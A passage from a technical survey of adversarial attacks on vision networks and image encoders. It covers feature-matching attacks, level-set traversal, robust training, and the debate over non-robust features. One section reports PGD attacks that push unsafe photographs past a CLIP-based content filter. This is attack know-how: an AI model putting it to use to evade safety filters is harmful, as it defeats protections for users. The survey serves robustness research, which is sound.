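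Mikriukov and colleagues used an algorithm to find the concepts by breaking the activations down into a few recurring patterns. In images of fire trucks attacked so that the network would classify them as taxis, patterns for the windshield and the bottom of the cabin remained, but their importance changed. The iterated gradient attack also produced a pattern with no close match in the original images and no clear meaning. PGD had a similar effect, while Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the fewest patterns.

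Mikriukov and colleagues found that attacks towards the same target class moved features in similar directions, whether they started from a vehicle, an animal or a fruit. The geometry of the last layer already predicts some similarity, so this finding alone doesn't show that the directions represent the target's content. Under neural collapse, the displacements between class means $\mu_t - \mu_i$ and $\mu_t - \mu_j$, from two different classes to the same target, have a cosine of exactly 0.5 whatever the number of classes, whereas displacements between two pairs of classes with no class in common have a cosine of 0. Mikriukov and colleagues also kept only the activations that rose, which removes much of what depends on the starting class.

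### The target's content or only its label

When an attack moves an image's feature vector near the mean of another class, the network may now represent the image as containing that class's content, or the attack may only have produced features that the last layer assigns to that class. In a fully collapsed layer, the position of the class mean can't distinguish these cases, because all training images of a class share one point. That point retains no information about colour, pose or background that varies within the class.

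A confident label also nearly guarantees that the features point toward the target mean. Ten centred class means span only nine dimensions, and the differences between logits depend only on the features' position in those nine. Among features of a given length, those along $\mu_t$ make the target most probable. In a ResNet-18 with 512 features, the other 503 dimensions don't affect the label, so an attacked image could differ greatly from a real member of the target class in those dimensions. Su and colleagues' averages would hide such differences if they varied from image to image.

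Two findings suggest that this happens. The drop that Steinberg and Munro found between the last features and the logits would occur if part of the displacement lay in directions that don't affect the logits. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the number of active autoencoder features far above normal in the last stage.

Averaging within an image can hide differences too. Many convolutional networks compute a feature vector for each patch and average these before the last layer. In an example from *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), a targeted attack towards "sombrero" flipped individual patches until they outweighed the rest, rather than shifting the whole image evenly. If each flipped patch moved fully from one class mean to the other, flipping just over half would change the label. Flipping 83% would bring the average within 11.4 degrees of the target mean, even though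 the remaining patches would still represent the original object.

An attacked image's content is easier to find in the intermediate layers, since the attack can succeed without making them resemble the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that when an image of a dog was attacked so that the network classified it as a car, its intermediate-layer features stayed mostly dog-like. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested how strongly the "zebra" score depended on various human-named concepts. The pattern of dependence differed between real zebras and images that a one-step attack had caused the network to classify as zebras.

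*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in a model that answers questions about images. PGD raised the probability of a chosen wrong answer and changed the activations of hundreds of autoencoder features. The features that changed most appeared random, with no obvious connection to the target. The perturbations also often stopped working when the researchers changed the prompt, which would be surprising if the model now represented the target object in the image.

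For standard networks, then, features that land near another class mean are good evidence about the label but weak evidence about content. The sofa channels and the sphere probe suggest that some properties of the target appear, but mostly in late layers, where they are hard to separate from the label. The result may differ when an attack has to change the predictions of several layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a classifier that combines such predictions and takes each image as input at several resolutions. Attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, although the multiple resolutions may partly explain this.

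## Attacks aimed at features instead of labels

An attack on a label only has to move the features across a boundary, which leaves most of the feature vector free to vary. An attacker can instead pick a complete feature vector, usually from another photograph, and search for a small change to the input that reproduces it. If the search succeeds, the network gives almost the same features to two images that look nothing alike. The attack therefore directly tests whether images with similar features have similar content.

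### Copying another image's features

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with a source image $x_s$ and a guide image $x_g$ from a different class. They searched for an image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x \lVert h_k(x) - h_k(x_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_s \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon,$$

where $h_k$ gives the activations of layer $k$. Their usual budget was 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

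They used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that accepts a lower and upper limit for each variable, but PGD can solve the same problem. If $J$ is the Jacobian of the chosen layer, half the squared distance has the gradient $J^\top(h_k(x) - h_k(x_g))$. A small $\ell_2$ step then moves the features along

$$JJ^\top\big(h_k(x_g) - h_k(x)\big).$$

This is the earlier formula for a label attack, with the vector from the current features to the guide's features replacing the mixture of boundary normals. The gradient goes to zero as the current features approach the guide's, so the attack converges at its target, whereas a label attack has no such point of convergence beyond the boundary.

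Sabour and colleagues found that an invisible perturbation was usually large enough to match features in a real network, even though matching every feature generally takes a larger input change than crossing a boundary. They attacked the 4,096 features in the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The table shows how much of the original distance between source and guide features remained after the attack, on average. It also includes two versions of the network with random, untrained weights.

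| Budget (out of 255) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random weights, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Random weights, ordinary | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The attack worked about as well on an untrained network. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself may be partly responsible. This result also means that an image can copy the guide's features without acquiring its visual content, since an untrained network has no learned features for wheels or fur.

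In a test of 100 image pairs on the trained network, the attacked image took the guide's label in 95 pairs and never kept the source's label. Other networks misclassified about 54% of the images made to attack a different network, but usually not as the guide's class. If the perturbation had added some of the guide's content to the picture, the other networks would probably have chosen the guide's class more often.

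Local linearity doesn't explain these attacks well. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, the attack never closed more than about a fifth of the distance to the target features. The real attack, with a large enough perturbation budget, closed at least half of it in every layer from the second convolution onwards, so the Jacobian at the source image poorly predicts where the attack ends.

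### Whether the copied features look typical

The attacked image's features could be close to the guide's and still be unusual for real images of that class. Sabour and colleagues tested this in several ways, first by comparing nearest neighbours. In CaffeNet, the attacked image and the guide shared all three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and at least two in 95%. In GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, the figures were 87% and 100%.

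They then fitted a Gaussian distribution, centred on the guide, to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and calculated how probable the attacked features were under it. The attacked features looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood. A second test, which compared the directions from each point to its neighbours, supported the same conclusion.

These results partly follow from the method. The attack minimises the distance to the guide, and the Gaussian peaks at the guide, so a vector that gets close enough will score well. The tests confirm that the optimiser brought the vector close to the guide, and that the remaining distance wasn't large compared with the normal spread of the class. They are weaker evidence that the attack found a region of typical features by itself.

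Features from a label attack weren't close to their own nearest neighbour, and a Gaussian centred on that neighbour described them poorly. They also kept more of the source image's activation pattern. Of the units in the last hidden layer that were active for either the source or the attacked image, 39% were active for both after a label attack and 12% after a feature attack. In the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 70% and 33%. The two objectives therefore produce different features even when the final label is the same, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that label attacks produce feature vectors unlike those of real images.

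For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. The method also often failed in the last hidden layer of a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

### Layerwise attacks on face recognition

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced the optimiser with a simpler loop. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis. Given a target vector $t$ for layer $l$, it computes

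$$\eta = \nabla_x\, \tfrac12 \lVert t - h_l(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

divides $\eta$ by its largest absolute entry, subtracts the result from the image and clips the pixels to their valid range. The pixel with the largest gradient therefore changes by 1 out of 255 at each step, and the others change in proportion. Unlike PGD, LOTS has no perturbation budget. It stops when the features are close enough to $t$, or gives up after 500 steps. The target can be any vector, such as the average of several images' features.

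Face recognition systems often discard the network's classification layer and compare a new photograph's features with a stored template. Rozsa and colleagues built templates for 2,622 people by averaging features from the VGG Face network. They then took one photograph each of 12 people, either from this set or outside it, and perturbed each photograph to match every template in turn. Attacks on the system's distance measure reached all their targets, while attacks on the complete classifier reached about 98%. The perturbations against the distance measure were also slightly less visible.

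Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems based on features are easier to attack. The acceptance threshold probably explains some of this. They set it so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would pass, which means an unaltered photograph of a stranger would match two or three of the 2,622 templates on average. To fool the classifier, by contrast, the image has to score higher for the target than for everyone else. A stricter threshold would narrow the gap but might not close it.

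### Standard and robust networks compared

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran feature attacks on standard and robust versions of ResNet-50. They used ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts a subset of the photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They trained the robust versions against seven-step $\ell_2$ PGD with a budget of 3. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by about 2 out of 255.

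| Network | Unperturbed images | PGD, $\ell_2$ budget 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet, robust | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, robust | 57.9% | 35.2% |

For their main quantitative result about features, they used PGD at a range of $\ell_2$ budgets to bring a source image's last-layer features as close as possible to those of a target image. In the standard network, the features came close to the target's while the image stayed near the source. In the robust network, the features came close only when the budget was far larger than the one used in training.

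The rest of the evidence consists of example images, many of them chosen at random. In representation inversion, Engstrom and colleagues ran the same search for 10,000 steps with practically no limit on how far the image could change. (They set the limit to 1,000, but no two images of this size can be more than 388 apart.) With the robust network, the image came to resemble the target, whatever the starting image. With the standard network, it usually still looked like the starting image, although its features now matched the target's. Starting from random noise didn't produce recognisable images with the standard network either.

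Inverting the robust network also worked for photographs from classes absent from its training data and for artificial patterns. Its features must therefore hold more information than is needed to tell the nine classes apart, unlike features under neural collapse.

To interpolate between two images, Engstrom and colleagues mixed their features and searched for an image with the mixed features:

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \big\lVert \lambda h(x_1) + (1-\lambda) h(x_2) - h(x) \big\rVert_2.$$

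In the robust network, the images turned gradually from one object into the other as $\lambda$ changed, while in the standard network they looked like two photographs laid on top of each other. The search had started from such a blend, so in the standard network it apparently found the required features without altering the picture much.

They also used PGD to maximise one feature at a time, $h_i(x_0 + \delta)$. In the robust network, a given feature tended to produce the same recognisable pattern from any starting image, and the test photographs that activated it most also contained that pattern. When they stopped as soon as the chosen feature exceeded all the others, the attack added "stripes" or "red limbs" to a photograph without replacing what was there. In the standard network, the results were mostly meaningless to a person. Other researchers have obtained clearer pictures from standard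 networks by adding random shifts or penalties to the search, but these additions make it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network.

Engstrom and colleagues suggest that in robust networks, similar features may require similar content. The budget measurement alone can't establish this. Suppose the network is roughly linear and $\sigma$ is the most that its Jacobian stretches any input change. Moving the features by a distance $D$ then requires an input change of at least $D/\sigma$. Adversarial training lowers $\sigma$ and so raises the budget, but the required change could in principle be large and still look like noise. The evidence that it looks like the target comes from the pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues didn't test whether people could identify them. (Label attacks on robust networks can also produce recognisable images, which raises the same problem.)

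In 2023, Feather and colleagues tested people on model metamers, synthetic images whose activations at some layer of a network match those of a natural image. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), participants sorted metamers from more than a dozen vision networks into 16 classes. They recognised some metamers made from early layers, but did little better than guessing on those from deep layers. Adversarial training reduced this difference between the networks and people more than the other remedies the researchers tried, but didn't eliminate it. This supports the direction of Engstrom and colleagues' result but counts against its strongest reading.

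Other networks have similar trouble with these images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used networks instead of people as observers, and these observers' ability to interpret metamers from standard networks dropped sharply for the last layer.

### Changing the content while the confidence stays the same

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) looked for large changes to an image that don't change a network's answer. Their method, level-set traversal, starts at a source image and moves towards a target image of another class. A level set is the set of inputs for which the network has the same confidence in a class. The gradient is perpendicular to this set, so a small step at right angles to the gradient hardly changes the confidence.

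The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the cross-entropy loss for the source's class at the current image $x$.
2. Take the difference $\Delta = x_t - x$ between the target and the current image, and remove the part along the gradient:
$$\Delta_\perp = \Delta - \frac{\Delta \cdot g}{\lVert g \rVert_2^2}\, g.$$
3. Add $0.01\,\Delta_\perp$ to the image.
4. Take a small step against $g$, changing no pixel value by more than 0.002, to regain any confidence lost because the level set is curved.
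5. Stop if the confidence is more than 0.2 below its value for the source image.

On ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran up to 400 rounds. Removing one direction out of 150,528 hardly restricts the movement, and if each step covers 1% of the remaining difference, only about 2% of the original difference is left after 400 rounds. They tested around 1,000 source images, with five targets each, on a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. The robust versions were adversarially trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. All pixel values run from 0 to 1.

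| | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, robust | DeiT-S, standard | DeiT-S, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square difference from target | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.046 |
| Largest difference from target | 0.046 | 0.746 | 0.116 | 0.821 |
| Confidence on source image | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Average confidence on straight line from source | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Average confidence within triangles | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

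In one example, a photograph of a goose gradually became what any person would call a Scottish terrier, but the standard ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with almost complete confidence. The final images for the robust DeiT-S showed traces of the source but looked much more like the target.

Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image, which the algorithm doesn't guarantee. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used ordinary targeted attacks to make the standard ResNet-50 assign images to another class, then drew a line from each perturbed image to a real photograph of that class. Along these lines, however, the median confidence over 1,000 pairs fell almost to zero. Level-set traversal finds images that don't have this drop, so a drop in confidence along one line doesn't show that two regions of the same class are disconnected.

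The triangles have the source image at one corner and two final images at the others. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-50 figures that adversarial training makes a network ignore more changes. The DeiT-S figures don't show this, since confidence within the triangles was about 80% of the confidence on the source for both versions. Many points in a triangle are blends in which the source is still plainly visible, so high confidence there isn't necessarily a mistake. Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries in robust networks, and a network with flatter boundaries should stay confident over more of the triangle anyway.

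### Two views of the same pair of images

PGD follows the gradient, so it finds small changes that strongly affect the network's output. Level-set traversal removes the gradient component from each step, so it finds large changes that barely affect the output. Both methods can arrive at the same image. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs, and its score for class A minus its score for class B is $10x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. The source $(0.1, 0)$ belongs to A and the target $(-0.1, 5)$ to B. Level-set traversal from the source keeps $x_1$ fixed and moves to $(0.1, 5)$, a large change that leaves the score difference the same. A PGD attack on the target reaches the same point by raising $x_1$ by 0.2, a small change that switches the class from B to A.

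Something similar should happen in a deep network. Apart from the small corrections in step 4, level-set traversal stops only when the remaining difference $x_t - x$ is parallel to the gradient. The shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation that brings the target to the source's level of confidence meets the same condition. For the standard ResNet-50, the final image differed from the target by about 2 out of 255 per pixel value, which is the size of an ordinary adversarial perturbation. The network classifies the unaltered terrier correctly, and this small difference is enough to stop the network from recognizing it, so it would be misleading to say that the network can't detect the terrier.

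For the robust ResNet-50, the attack images ended about 7 out of 255 from the target, outside the region covered by the network's training. On CIFAR-10, they ended 28 to 32 away for robust networks and 5 away for a standard one. Adversarial training thus moved these images farther from the target, as one would expect if it enlarges margins, but did not eliminate them.

Researchers call this failure to respond to meaningful changes excessive invariance. Balasubramanian and colleagues trace the idea to Jacobsen and colleagues, who in 2018 used invertible networks to make large changes to an image without changing the network's activations. Adversarial training can also cause excessive invariance if the perturbation budget is too large. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier with a proven accuracy of 87% for any $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to 0.4. Perturbations of that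 size can change which digit a person sees, and Tramèr and colleagues used them to reduce the classifier's agreement with people to 60%. The proof remained valid, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original label even when the digit people saw had changed.

Level-set traversal holds only the confidence in one class constant, so the features may change a great deal. Feature attacks provide a stronger example because they match the features themselves. Sabour and colleagues perturbed a source image so that it still looked like the source but had almost the same features as a guide image. The attacked image differs from the source only slightly in pixels but greatly in features, and the reverse is true when it is compared with the guide. Every successful feature attack with a small budget produces both mismatches, so images that are close in a standard network's feature space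 need not have similar content.

### Current image encoders

Search engines and content filters now often compare the features of general-purpose encoders directly, so the problem matters in practice. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked a filter that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored images. They used a version of PGD, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, to move the features of photographs that the filter should block towards those of 16 harmless images. The attack didn't use the stored images. The share of photographs that the filter labelled as unsafe fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with an ordinary CLIP encoder, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with a robust one.

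The robust encoder had learned to keep its features close to the original CLIP features under a feature attack of up to 4/255. Croce and colleagues repeated the inversion test from a grey image, and again the robust encoder produced recognisable pictures while the ordinary one produced noise.

Another test compared the encoders with human judgement without relying on reconstructions. Given a reference image and two others, it measured how often each encoder matched people's choice of the more similar image. On unaltered images, the ordinary encoder matched 87.2% of the time and the robust one 90.6%. Under attacks of up to 4/255, the figures fell to 0% and 74.3%. Adversarial training therefore brought feature distance closer to perceived similarity even on unaltered images, though only slightly.

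An image can match a target without showing any object. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a blank white image and proposed 50,000 random changes, each to one colour channel of one pixel. They kept a change only if it raised the cosine similarity to a chosen target. This random search uses no gradients. The results look like white images with scattered coloured dots.

| | OpenCLIP | DINOv3 |
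|---|---|---|
| Target for each ImageNet class | Features of a caption | Average features of 50 photographs |
| Values changed | 0.29% | 0.61% |
| Intended class ranked first out of 1,000 | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| Mean similarity to target, dotted image | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Mean similarity to target, real photographs | 0.27 | 0.58 |

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3 learned from images without captions. With the same number of random dots, the intended class ranked no better than chance, so the search was essential. Larger DINOv3 models were harder to fool, with the success rate falling from 96.5% for the smallest to 72.5% for the largest.

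A cosine of 0.33 corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees, so the dotted image is still far from the caption. It is closer than real photographs only because captions and photographs are always far apart in CLIP. This is a much looser match than the one Sabour and colleagues achieved. The dots also worked only for the encoder they were made for. DINOv3 ranked the right class first for only 0.6% of the dotted images made for OpenCLIP. Mild compression or cropping also removed much of the effect.

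Gradient methods can show that the same distance measure responds too little to some changes and too much to others. *JLD* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only the feature changes that affect an encoder's output, and tests it on eight images with perturbations of equal average size. Perturbations chosen to leave this measure unchanged scored about 1.2 times as high as random noise on it, but 14.5 times as high as random noise on LPIPS, an older measure built on a different network. Perturbations chosen to maximise the new measure scored 134 times as high as random noise on it, but only 1.2 times as high on LPIPS. The two measures rank these two kinds of perturbation in opposite orders, and the experiment by itself doesn't show which measure is closer to human perception.

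All these images came out of a search, so they may be ones that nobody would meet by accident. *Same Space or Not* (2026) uses images that no one has optimised against an encoder. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four views, one of which contradicts the others because, for example, an object has moved or two have changed places. The view whose features are least similar to the rest is taken as the encoder's answer. Encoders from the CLIP, DINOv2 and vision transformer families were right about 17% to 22% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When objects had changed places, none of them scored above 10%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the features respond to something, perhaps the camera's position, that makes a consistent view look like the odd one out. Feature distance combines many properties of an image, so a small distance doesn't show which of them two images share.

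## Whether attack directions carry features of the target class

When a label attack makes a network classify a dog as a frog, the perturbation usually looks like noise. It might still contain faint patterns found in photographs of frogs but not of dogs. Or it might exploit a quirk of that network unrelated to frogs. In that case, researchers could use attack paths to study the network's weights, but not to learn what distinguishes frogs from dogs in the data.

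### Useful features that are easy to flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks do change patterns that predict the target class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, so the term covers much more than a network's activations. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

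$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class on unmodified inputs, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. For example, suppose every input has $x_1 = y$ and $x_2 = 0.05y$, where the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Either number identifies the class, but an attack that can change each by 0.1 can reverse the sign of $x_2$ and not of $x_1$. A network trained only for accuracy may therefore use $x_2$.

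*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves a stronger result for one kind of structured data. On this data, standard training mainly learns the non-robust features, and adversarial perturbations point in the opposite direction to those features. Only experiments can show whether photographs contain such features.

### Training a network on mislabelled attacks

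Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a new network on attacked images that all seemed to have the wrong labels.

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image. In one version $t$ is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, with the last class followed by the first.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted $\ell_2$ PGD, with a budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the image as $t$.
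4. Label the perturbed image $t$. A person sees an ordinary photograph with what is nearly always the wrong label.
5. Train a new network on these images from scratch, then test it on unperturbed images with their correct labels.

They did the same for Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
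| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in that dataset are dog breeds. If the test set has the same proportions, a network that always predicted "dog" would score 58%.

The fixed-target version is more informative. In CIFAR-10's list, "frog" comes after "dog", so every training image labelled "frog" shows a dog that the attack has perturbed towards "frog". The new network could learn to classify dogs as frogs or to associate the perturbation's pattern with "frog". When Ilyas and colleagues tested it on unperturbed images, it assigned 43.7% to the correct class and 16.2% to the next class in the list. So it relied more on the pattern than on the visible animal, and the pattern must also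 occur in ordinary photographs of frogs.

They repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on a robust network. The new network predicted the correct class for only 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%. The attack had the same budget but could rarely change the robust network's prediction, so training on perturbations of this size doesn't teach the correct classes unless they also move a network's prediction towards the target.

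The result may also explain why attacks transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and those that scored highest on ordinary test images were also fooled most often by attacks computed on the ResNet-50. They conclude that the attacks transfer because the networks use similar non-robust features. With only five architectures, some other similarity to the ResNet-50 could account for both the test scores and the transfer. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that the shortest perturbations for different images tend to share a few directions, and also interprets this as a sign that networks rely on simple, brittle features of the data.

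### Whether information leaks through the perturbation

Random targets allow another explanation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate it in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can change it by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature averages zero under both labels. The attack then raises the average to 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and lowers it to −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A new network can learn from this small difference and then classify ordinary cats and dogs very well, even though the feature is robust.

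*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only ten features from a robust linear model. Its test accuracy was 23.5% with random targets and 6.8% with fixed ones. Leakage therefore accounts for part of the 63.3% accuracy in the random-target version, and perhaps for more than Goh found, since a deep robust network would have richer features. It doesn't account for the fixed-target result, because the attack lowers a cat image's robust feature only from 1 to 0.9 while the label changes to "dog", so a classifier trained on that feature would label cats as dogs.

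*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In a variant, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A new network trained on those pictures and labels classified 91% of the digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's predictions.

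In Wallace's experiments, the labels came from the first network's predictions. In the fixed-target experiment, anyone could write the labels down without consulting a network, so all the information about the first network must be in the perturbations. What the new network learned from them must also help it classify ordinary photographs. Distillation describes how the information gets from one network to the other, and that information could still consist of non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they had this kind of distillation in mind.

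### Attacks that teach nothing about the target

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that fool one network but almost no others. The method uses the attacked network $f$ and ten other networks $f_i$, all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. It minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_i L(f_i, x, y),$$

so $f$ has to predict the target class $t$ while the other networks keep predicting the true class $y$. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with ordinary PGD and with the modified attack. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network assigned unperturbed test images to their correct class and to the next class.

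| Attack | Fools $f$ | Transfers to a new network | Correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The modified attack fooled $f$ almost every time, but a network trained on its images learned nothing useful about the target classes. So a perturbation can change a network's prediction without containing any pattern that other networks associate with the target class.

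These perturbations may still contain non-robust features of the true class, because the second term of the objective rewards changes that make the ten other networks more confident in that class. Since the new training label is $t$, those features would also teach the network the wrong answer. Nakkiran says that an alternative, which subtracts the other networks' average gradient towards $t$, works well for small budgets. Training on images made this way would be a cleaner test.

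The table also qualifies the original result, since whether networks rely more on the perturbation than on the visible animal evidently depends on the attack. With ordinary $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the new network chose the next class more often than the correct one, so it relied more on the animal.

In a second experiment, Nakkiran removed non-robust features from the data. Each image was entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images had the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even if an attack changes every pixel by nearly 0.9. Yet when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to fit 99.9% of 10,000 such images, changes of 0.01 per pixel could change the network's prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch and became vulnerable as it learned to fit the wrong labels.

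Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that many of the adversarial examples found by standard methods come from useful features, and that removing accidents of training wouldn't be enough to make networks robust. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

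Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, which is broad enough to include such accidents. For example, the tilted boundary described earlier comes from the function $x_1 + 10x_2$, which separates the points $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, but a small change to $x_2$ reverses the function's sign. The function therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although $x_2$ carries no information about the class.

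The relabelling experiment is stricter than the definition. An attack on this classifier moves $(1, 0)$ to roughly $(0.98, -0.2)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to roughly $(-0.98, 0.2)$, and the two points then swap labels. A new linear classifier trained on them would misclassify both original points. A network can do well in the fixed-target experiment only if the perturbations contain something that varies with the class in natural images.

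### Features that only supervised training finds useful

Ilyas and colleagues also separated the two kinds of feature by feature matching, the technique from the previous section. For each training image, they started from a different random image and changed it until its last-layer features matched those of the training image. They gave the new image the training image's label. When the features came from a robust network, standard training on the new images gave a classifier with 85.4% accuracy without an attack and 48.2% under $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.25. Standard training on the original images gave 95.3% without an attack and 4.5% under the same attacks.

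When the features came from a standard network, the new images mostly looked like their random starting points. A network trained on them still reached 87.7% accuracy, but only 0.8% under attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether images built from a network's features are also useful for training without labels. They trained some networks on these images with ordinary supervision, and others to match altered copies of an image, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and compared its accuracy with that of the same method trained on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, images built from a robust network's features gave at least 79% of the accuracy from ordinary images under all four methods, while images built from a standard network's features gave as little as 31%.

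Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for supervised training and not truly useful. The experiment may not support so strong a conclusion, because most of what is visible in these images comes from their starting points and is unrelated to the labels. Nothing in training without labels would favour a faint pattern over the rest of the image, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. The result does show that networks rely on these patterns much less when they are trained without labels.

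They also found that the classifier trained on the robust images was much less robust to AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The original measurements used $\ell_2$ attacks, and features that are robust to perturbations bounded in one norm aren't necessarily robust to those bounded in the other.

### What the superposition account adds

Gorton and Lewis interpret the relabelling result differently. They suggest that an attack combines many useful features that interfere with the target because they share dimensions with it, so a new network can learn something about ordinary images from the attacked ones. They also use this to explain why perturbations look like noise, since the attack has to change many otherwise unrelated features. Ilyas and colleagues say perturbations look like noise because a predictive pattern needn't mean anything to people.

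Both accounts can be true of a single perturbation. In the earlier example with four classes in two dimensions, two thirds of the change in the logit gap came from the inputs for the source and target classes, which are real evidence for the target. The rest was interference from a third class. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and present it as a complement to explanations based on the data.

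The accounts differ more in what they can predict. The superposition account predicts the best perturbation for a linear network, whereas the theory of non-robust features doesn't predict what those features look like. It does imply that a network with plenty of dimensions will still be vulnerable if the data contain brittle patterns. Widening the last layer of an image classifier barely protected it, which fits this implication, but superposition in earlier layers would also fit.

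Running the relabelling experiment on Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic task could help separate them, because one could measure how much of each perturbation is real evidence for the target class and how much a new network learns from the rest.

### Why attacks on robust networks become recognisable

For robust networks, people can often see features of the target class in the perturbation. Tsipras and colleagues reported this in 2019, and Santurkar and colleagues used it the same year to generate images with a single robust classifier. Their method was ordinary targeted PGD with a perturbation budget far larger than the one used in training. Researchers call the underlying property perceptually aligned gradients, because changing an image in the direction that raises a class's score also makes it look more like that class to people.

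Ilyas and colleagues derive a simple version of this property for two classes with Gaussian distributions centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its gradient points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ rather than along $\mu$, the direction of the line between the class means. The directions differ because the classifier gives extra weight to input features that vary little within a class, even if the classes differ little in them.

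Training against $\ell_2$ attacks leaves the learned mean unchanged but replaces the covariance with

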